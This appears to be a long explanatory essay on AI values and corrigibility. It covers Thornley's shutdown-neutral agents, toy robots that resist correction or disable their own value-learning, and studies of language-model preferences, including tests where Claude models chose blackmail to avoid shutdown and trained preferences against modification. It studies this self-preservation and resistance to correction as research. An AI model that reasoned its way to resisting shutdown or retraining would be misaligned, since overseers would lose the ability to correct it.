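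McCluskey told Dai that he saw no clear disagreement between this approach and his own. But they seem to differ about timing, since Dai wanted to understand the method before relying on an AI that used it. A deeper objection is that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, any more than there is a correct favourite food. In that case, whichever method the builders choose will carry some of their own values into the future.

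### Desires about one's own desires

People already have desires about which of their desires to keep. Mary wants cake, for example, but she also wants to stop wanting it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls the second desire higher-order, because it concerns another desire. On his account, a desire is a person's own if she has the right kind of higher-order desire about it. Mary's concern for her health is then her own in a way that her craving isn't. *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* (Sayre-McCord and Smith, 2014) describes Frankfurt's account as the most influential.

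If higher-order desires were stable, they might play part of the role of a utility function. Byrnes's explanation of where they come from gives little reason to expect them to be stable. In a utility maximiser, they copy the ordinary desires. For example, a chess robot that wants to win also wants to go on wanting to win.

Byrnes thinks that in people they come mostly from what he calls Approval Reward, a hypothetical part of the brain's reward system that makes it pleasant when someone we are paying attention to is pleased with us. It also responds when we only imagine what our friends and heroes would think. Someone saving up for a car, for example, may feel proud each time she puts money aside, months before she has the car.

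Because this reward responds to thoughts as well as actions, it can make a desire feel good or bad. Mary wishes she didn't want cake because the people she admires wouldn't be impressed if they could read her mind. But if they admire people who grow and change, she will want to change too. This is why people can welcome how parenthood will change their values and still refuse a drug that might make them addicts.

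Byrnes mentions two complications. Mary's desires affect whom she admires, which affects what she wants to want, and this loop can mildly lock in her desires. She may also want to impress a particular person next year, which is an ordinary goal, so she has the ordinary reason to keep it until then.

His theory therefore supports Pope's view that it is normal for people's values to change, but it doesn't show where the changes would lead in someone who could rewrite herself. One reader claimed to have replaced the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character type. The reader had almost never felt proud of selfish acts before, but reported starting to, and being hardly affected by the deaths of loved ones. This is only one person's account of their own mind, but if it is accurate, changing whom one wants to impress can change much else, and an AI might be able to make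 such a change far more thoroughly.

Byrnes expects AIs that learn mainly from rewards to lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately put it in, and he isn't sure it would work if they did. Without it, he thinks, reflection would mostly make an AI better at pursuing the desires it already had. An AI with two competing desires can keep both. Suppose its utility is the logarithm of the hours it spends on dogs plus the logarithm of the hours it spends on diamonds. Each extra hour on either adds less than the hour before, so the AI will divide a ten-hour day equally between them and has no reason to give up either.

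### When the first values are wrong

Whether stability is desirable depends on the values it protects. The chess robot would protect its utility function even if its designers had meant to reward draws as well and were trying to correct their mistake. Everitt and colleagues' theorem shows that realistic agents are safe from harmful self-modification, but they list this resistance to correction as a remaining problem. Such agents lack what Nate Soares and colleagues had called corrigibility in 2015, which means cooperating with people who try to correct them or shut them down. A later commenter in Dai and McCluskey's thread observed that what one person calls reflective stability, another calls incorrigibility.

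Everitt and colleagues' second problem concerns agents that are supposed to learn their values. Suppose a household robot will make 100 drinks. Its designers gave it a placeholder utility function that assigns 1 to each cup of tea and 0 to each cup of coffee. Before it makes any drinks, it is due to ask its owner which she prefers and adopt a function that rewards that drink. The robot thinks there is a 70% chance that she will say coffee.

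The robot expects to make 30 cups of tea on average if it asks, but it will make 100 if it disables the part of itself that updates the function. So a realistic agent stops itself from learning, even though its designers built it to learn.

The usual remedy is to keep the function fixed and have the robot learn about the world. Suppose its function gives 1 for each drink that its owner likes, and it is unsure which drink that is:

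| What the robot's function rewards | Expected score if it asks | Expected score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, until the owner answers | 30 | 100 |
| Whatever the owner likes | 100 | 70 |

The second robot wants to ask because, without an answer, its best option is to make coffee, which is right 70% of the time. Her reply doesn't change its values.

This works while the robot is unsure. If asking takes as long as making one drink, the robot can score at most 99 by asking, so it will stop asking once it is more than 99% sure of the answer. That is harmless if the function is right. But suppose the designers defined "likes" as "finishes the cup". The robot may discover that people nearly always finish very small cups. When its owner complains about how little coffee she gets, the robot already has evidence that she "likes" it as defined, and it will resist any attempt to change the definition.

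Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent may also stop exploring. Trying an unfamiliar option now and then usually lowers expected utility, so an agent whose designers told it to explore has a reason to remove the habit. It may then never discover mistakes in its beliefs about the world.

Designers face the same choice when they decide how long to keep reshaping an AI's desires, a question Byrnes considers in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). If they keep adjusting the desires to fit its rewards, the AI may learn to want whatever exploits a flaw in the rewards. If they stop early, its desires will depend on the order of its experiences, and it will have to decide for itself how they apply to things it hasn't encountered before.

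### An agent that doesn't mind when it is switched off

Thornley, who argued that agents don't need complete preferences, has proposed using gaps in an agent's preferences to get around part of this problem. His proposal is meant to make the agent let people turn it off, whatever its values are, but not to make it accept new values.

The obvious approach, making the agent indifferent to shutdown, requires a very delicate balance. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between a short life with five paperclips and a long life with five. If it finds a way to make a sixth paperclip in the long life, it will prefer the long life and may resist shutdown. If it finds a way to make a sixth in the short life, it may try to get itself switched off. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the two lives, it may still have no preference between them after one gains a paperclip.

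In the design Thornley developed in papers from 2024 and 2025, the agent has preferences only between lives of the same length. It prefers a two-hour life with five paperclips to a two-hour life with four, but it has no preference between any two-hour life and any three-hour life, no matter how many paperclips each contains. Gaps in human preferences are rarely so wide. For example, someone who can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream will pick the pistachio if the mint has raisins in it.

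Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always picks that option, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. To train an agent to lack preferences between lives of different lengths, he lowers its reward when it keeps choosing lives of the same length, and prevents it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. Its best strategy is then to choose a length at random. He and his colleagues tried this on some simple agents, and it worked well.

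This needn't produce an agent that resists shutdown half the time, because outside training no action makes any length certain. If the agent tries to stop people from switching it off, it might fail, and if it does nothing, they might leave it on. So every option gives each length some chance. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as a customer with no preference between the flavours on a prize wheel won't bribe the ice-cream seller to bias the spin.

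In Thornley's example, resisting shutdown costs the agent one paperclip and greatly improves its chance of a long life:

| | Chance of a short life | Paperclips in a short life | Chance of a long life | Paperclips in a long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the short lives with each other and the long lives with each other. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent allows it. It behaves as if it were certain that its actions could not affect when people switch it off.

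The argument covers every case in which resistance uses up something the agent could have used for its goals, and Thornley thinks nearly all cases are like this. One exception is when the agent blocks its off switch by accident, as it would if the best place for a paperclip factory happened to be on top of the only switch. Thornley proposes having several switches.

A second exception arises if the agent thinks that resisting and surviving would show it was powerful enough to make ten paperclips in the second period. Resisting would then be better in a long life and worse in a short one, so the rule does not determine whether to resist. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be even better evidence of power. In his example, the effort raises its chance of a long life only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

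### Would the agent keep its gaps?

Thornley says that an agent could keep the gaps in its preferences without being exploited, because sticking to a plan protects it from money pumps. It might still fill the gaps for some other reason.

Suppose someone offers the agent in the table a rewrite that would make it prefer long lives. If the rewrite means one fewer paperclip whatever happens, the agent refuses it for the same reason that it doesn't resist shutdown. But suppose the rewrite also speeds up its factory, so that it would make two paperclips in a short life and four in a long one, even after using some resources to avoid shutdown. Both figures are better than the one and three it expects now, so it accepts, and from then on it cares how long it lives.

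The agent's goal was to make paperclips, not to stay neutral about shutdown, so it stayed neutral only as long as losing that neutrality would have meant fewer paperclips. A contract like the one Wentworth and Lorell proposed for subagents might also give it a reason to abandon neutrality, if the contract improved the outcomes in which it runs for a long time without changing their probability.

Thornley thinks a related danger, that the agent will build other agents to resist shutdown on its behalf, is unlikely. Exact copies are easy to make and would be neutral too, whereas making a capable agent that wasn't neutral would probably require a new round of training. The first agent would then risk the new one not doing what it wanted, and people could watch for such projects more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown. The same obstacles would make some self-modifications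 less attractive, though not one that someone else had already prepared.

The design also doesn't make an agent welcome new goals. If its owners tried to make it want staples while it was running, it would expect no more paperclips in either a short life or a long one. If it gave up one paperclip to stop them, it could expect none in a short life but two in a long one, so it would resist. The owners would have to switch it off before changing its goals, and even this works only if the agent doesn't count what happens after the restart as part of the same life.

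### Values about how to act now

Most of these conflicts arise because the agent cares about the distant future and treats its own values as a means of shaping it. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that we don't need to build AIs with long-term goals that we would be happy to see them pursue to the extreme. An AI could instead care about how it acts, as an honest person cares about not lying.

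*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that people's preferences change. If Mary wants cake on Monday and a diet on Friday, it is unclear what an AI that aims to satisfy her preferences should do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest it should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to negotiate and agree on. A good human assistant can work for Mary for years without deciding which of her preferences is final. They also think tools can have preferences that are consistent within one task without fitting a single utility function.

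Values that work as rules for an AI's own conduct, rather than as goals, may be easier to correct but also easier to lose. Suppose an AI's owners plan to rewrite it so that it will tell 100 lies, and it can stop them only by telling one lie now. An AI that wants as few lies as possible will lie, because one is fewer than 100. An AI that won't lie tells the truth and lets them rewrite it. Its owners can therefore change it just as easily when they are wrong about what it should become as when they are right.

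The second AI still cares about its own future, and it can argue against the rewrite or refuse to help with it without saying anything false. Whether it does so depends on what else it values, because a rule against lying doesn't settle that, just as the rule about umbrellas didn't.

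## What language models' preferences look like

Developers train a large language model to predict text and then to behave like a helpful assistant. Any values the model has come from this training, rather than from a utility function or a list of shards that someone wrote into it. To find out what form these values take, researchers have asked models to choose between outcomes many thousands of times.

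### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, answering only "A" or "B". The roughly 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The order of the options can affect a model's answer, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the results. A model that always answers "A" therefore counts as choosing each outcome in a pair half the time.

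They then fitted a utility function to these percentages. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve. If two outcomes have curves with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, the model picks the first one with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if a parrot has a mean utility of 1 and a holiday has a mean of 2, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the holiday about 84% of the time.

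The fitted utility function predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices, and larger models had fewer circular preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues sampled three outcomes at random, the largest models' choices formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. Choosing at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to compare 144 teaching scenarios and got a similar result. Its choices were transitive 99.78% of the time, and a utility function matched 92.79% of them. GPT-5.1 had consistent preferences even on questions that divided the education experts he consulted, such as how an AI tutor should respond to a student's emotions.

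The larger models in Mazeika and colleagues' study also came closer to maximising expected utility in some other ways. The value they gave a lottery was closer to the average value of its prizes. When asked an open question, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

These utility functions are more informative than the one we could invent for a robot that always turns left, because they predict choices that the researchers didn't use to fit them. They may also correspond to something inside the models. Mazeika and colleagues could estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and this worked better in larger models. But this doesn't show that the models use that information to decide what to do.

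### Improving one of the options

A model could have consistent preferences over a fixed list of outcomes and still respond strangely when one of them improves. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested for this by extending the sweetening test, which adds a dollar to one of two options. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. They kept 100 of these seven-step "ladders" after several checks, including that GPT-5.5 put the steps in the intended order.

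They then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question 20 times. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome as it improved. Someone who prefers a decent generator to a weekend away should also prefer an excellent generator to the same weekend. So a coherent model's curve should never dip. These are the percentages of curves without a dip for some of the models:

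| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

All three GPT-5.4 models did better with reasoning, where the model works through the question before answering, but GLM-4.5 did worse. Size didn't reliably help either. The full GPT-5.4 did worse than Mini, and even with reasoning it scored slightly below Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model that got 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge as models become more capable.

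The test is strict, though, because each curve has six steps from one version to the next, and a single dip makes the curve fail. If dips occurred independently, a score of 58.6% would mean that about 91% of steps had no dip, and 41.3% would mean about 86%. A utility function could therefore predict most of a model's individual choices even if many of the model's curves had dips. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, but they disagree about whether larger models are more coherent.

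### Incoherence or preferential gaps?

Ajayi and colleagues interpret a dip as a circular preference, in which a model prefers the excellent generator to the decent one, the decent one to the weekend, and the weekend to the excellent generator. They show that the models could usually identify the better generator. When GPT-5.4 without reasoning compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one 99.0% of the time.

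But a model with preferential gaps could produce the same results. The collector who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album might, if forced to answer, pick the egg over the album, and then the album over the egg with a dollar. She would still always take the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. Her curve would dip, but she has no circular preference, because her choices between the egg and the album don't express a preference.

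Ajayi and colleagues report that the models nearly always chose decisively, with win rates near 0 or 1 rather than one half. But they ran the models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer every time. A model that leans 51% towards the generator would then look as decisive as one that is certain. The win rates therefore don't rule out gaps in the models' preferences, which Thornley's agents would show by choosing at random. Repeating a question at this setting also adds little information, at least when the model doesn't reason first.

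The scoring is also a problem because a flat curve counts as coherent. A model that rejected all seven versions of the generator would pass, whereas one that tossed a fair coin for every answer would pass less than once in 500 times. So an agent that chose at random within its preferential gaps would score very poorly.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curves were notably flat. With reasoning, only 58.0% of its curves showed a reliable trend, the lowest figure for any model tested. It may have had good reasons to ignore the improvements, since even the best generator is worth less than a cure for cancer. A flat curve near 0 or 1 fits such a strong preference, but one near 0.5 could mean a wide preferential gap, or just that the model always picks whichever option comes first.

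A better test would allow a "no preference" answer and sample the model's responses at an ordinary temperature. If the model has a preferential gap, a small improvement to one option should leave its choice unsettled, and a large enough improvement should settle it. If its answers merely reflect the wording, paraphrasing the options should change them even after a large improvement.

Ajayi and colleagues suspect that each comparison may trigger a different response to how the options are framed. That would fit shard theory's prediction that values are active only in some contexts. Dips were also less common on some subjects than on others. Without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom. The team suggests that the models reproduce human disagreements found in their training data. But there were only four ladders about life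 and species and three about personal freedom, so the difference might just reflect the wording of those few outcomes.

### Do preferred outcomes motivate the models?

Even a perfectly coherent ranking might have no effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted a utility function to the choices of each of seven models, and these functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then offered each model outcomes that it had ranked high or low.

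Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won, such as saving a number of people or animals, or a political policy. The model wrote each pair of entries under two prompts, one offering an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes offered.

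Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 of these pairs, and ran similar comparisons to check that the models could write better or worse when something else in the prompt changed:

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize | Low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Asks for a special effort | Doesn't ask | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
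| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Bigger differences in utility didn't help, and the models' essays were no better even when 1,000 lives could be saved than when nothing was at stake. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference either.

Asking the models for a special effort improved their work, so they weren't already doing their best, as a conscientious writer would whatever the prize. Perhaps they didn't believe that the sponsor existed, but then it is harder to explain why harmful causes made their work worse. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that the models' developers had probably trained them to avoid, so a learned reluctance might explain this result without any weighing of outcomes.

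The fitted utility function therefore seems to describe how the models answer questions about outcomes, rather than what motivates them in general. It may still matter in other situations. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026), in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models available, so newer ones might behave differently.

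### How far trained values carry over

If a single utility function controlled all of a model's behaviour, changing the function should affect all of that behaviour. Training experiments at Anthropic, which makes Claude, suggest that a change to a model's values can have much narrower effects, depending on how developers make the change.

The experiments began with fictional dilemmas in which an AI had access to tools such as email and could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the bad behaviour of Claude 4 models in these tests largely to gaps in their safety training. That training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, and the good behaviour it produced didn't fully carry over to situations where the model could act. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name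 other than Claude.

Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training data it fell to about 1%. But training on such similar cases didn't improve the model's behaviour in a broader set of tests.

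Kutasov and colleagues then tried conversations in which a person faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI never had to decide whether to blackmail anyone itself. Training on 3 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the earlier dilemmas. It also improved behaviour in the broader tests. The results depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

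Training on documents about those principles and stories about AIs behaving well also helped, cutting the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through further training by reward. Values that a model learns from explanations can therefore carry over to quite different situations.

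How often this happens is less clear. Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

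These findings are compatible, because Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing tests could already measure. A developer who knows the problem can check whether a remedy carries over and try another if it doesn't, which is harder for a situation nobody has thought of. The results also don't support a simple choice between one utility function and many separate habits. Some training has narrow effects, which look more like habits, but a model that learns from giving advice and applies the lesson to its own conduct must be using something more general.

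### Do models try to keep their values?

Mazeika and colleagues also measured models' preferences about their own future preferences. They described futures in which one of a model's current preferences had reversed, and compared how much the model favored each future with the size of the reversal. For example, if a model strongly prefers a cure for cancer to a parrot and slightly prefers a parrot to a goldfish, reversing the first preference is the larger change. Larger models more strongly favored futures with small reversals over those with large ones.

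That is roughly what we would expect from the argument for goal preservation. But the measure doesn't show whether a model is averse to change in general. A model with an equally strong aversion to every reversal would show no correlation, and one that favored small changes but not large ones might look strongly opposed to change. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

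The blackmail tests come closer to showing resistance in action. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that they had been given a goal and couldn't pursue it if the company shut them down. This is essentially Omohundro's argument, though the goal came from the prompt and the company was fictional. The training on advice, though fairly small in amount, changed how Claude Sonnet 4 responded to a threat to its goal. In the same kind of situation, it considered blackmail but rejected it on the grounds that the company had the right to change its priorities.

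Such explanations may become less useful as evidence, because a future model might protect its goals without saying so. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Training can also change whether a model says it wants to stay the same. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) used 6,000 dialogues to train 30 versions of existing models to describe themselves in different ways. This changed their stated preferences about being modified, replaced or copied, and about what their successors should be like. Some versions refused changes to themselves, and approved of copying themselves, more often than the original models did. But the models only answered isolated hypothetical questions and could not act on their choices.

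In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started from a blank prompt, wrote a draft, tried it out in test conversations, and decided whether to adopt it. It could then continue or declare that no further changes were needed. Depending on the run, Stroganov told the model to make itself better, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it wanted.

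Across 54 runs, whether a model stopped depended more on which model it was than on these instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in every run, and Opus usually stopped after one to three rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only 11% of its runs. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the usual limit of 20 rounds. The run reached 101 rounds, with the model still adding details like procedures for calming people in a crisis.

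All six models nevertheless kept writing about honesty, clarity and curiosity, though often in different words. GPT-4o did so even after 100 rewrites. A model can therefore keep the same stated values even if it is never satisfied with its instructions. Stroganov measured only the content of the prompts, so a prompt with praise for honesty might have had little effect on whether the model told the truth.

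The rewrites also didn't change the model's weights, the numbers that its developers adjust during training. A language model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, so they most likely carry its values. If the weights inclined a model to write about honesty in the first round, they would still do so in the hundredth.

None of these experiments can show what a model would do if it were free to change its weights. A closer test would be to let a model choose its successor's training data, let the successor choose the data for the next model, and check how each one behaved. Even if the first model chose examples to make its successor honest, the successor might learn to be honest only in situations like those in the examples.
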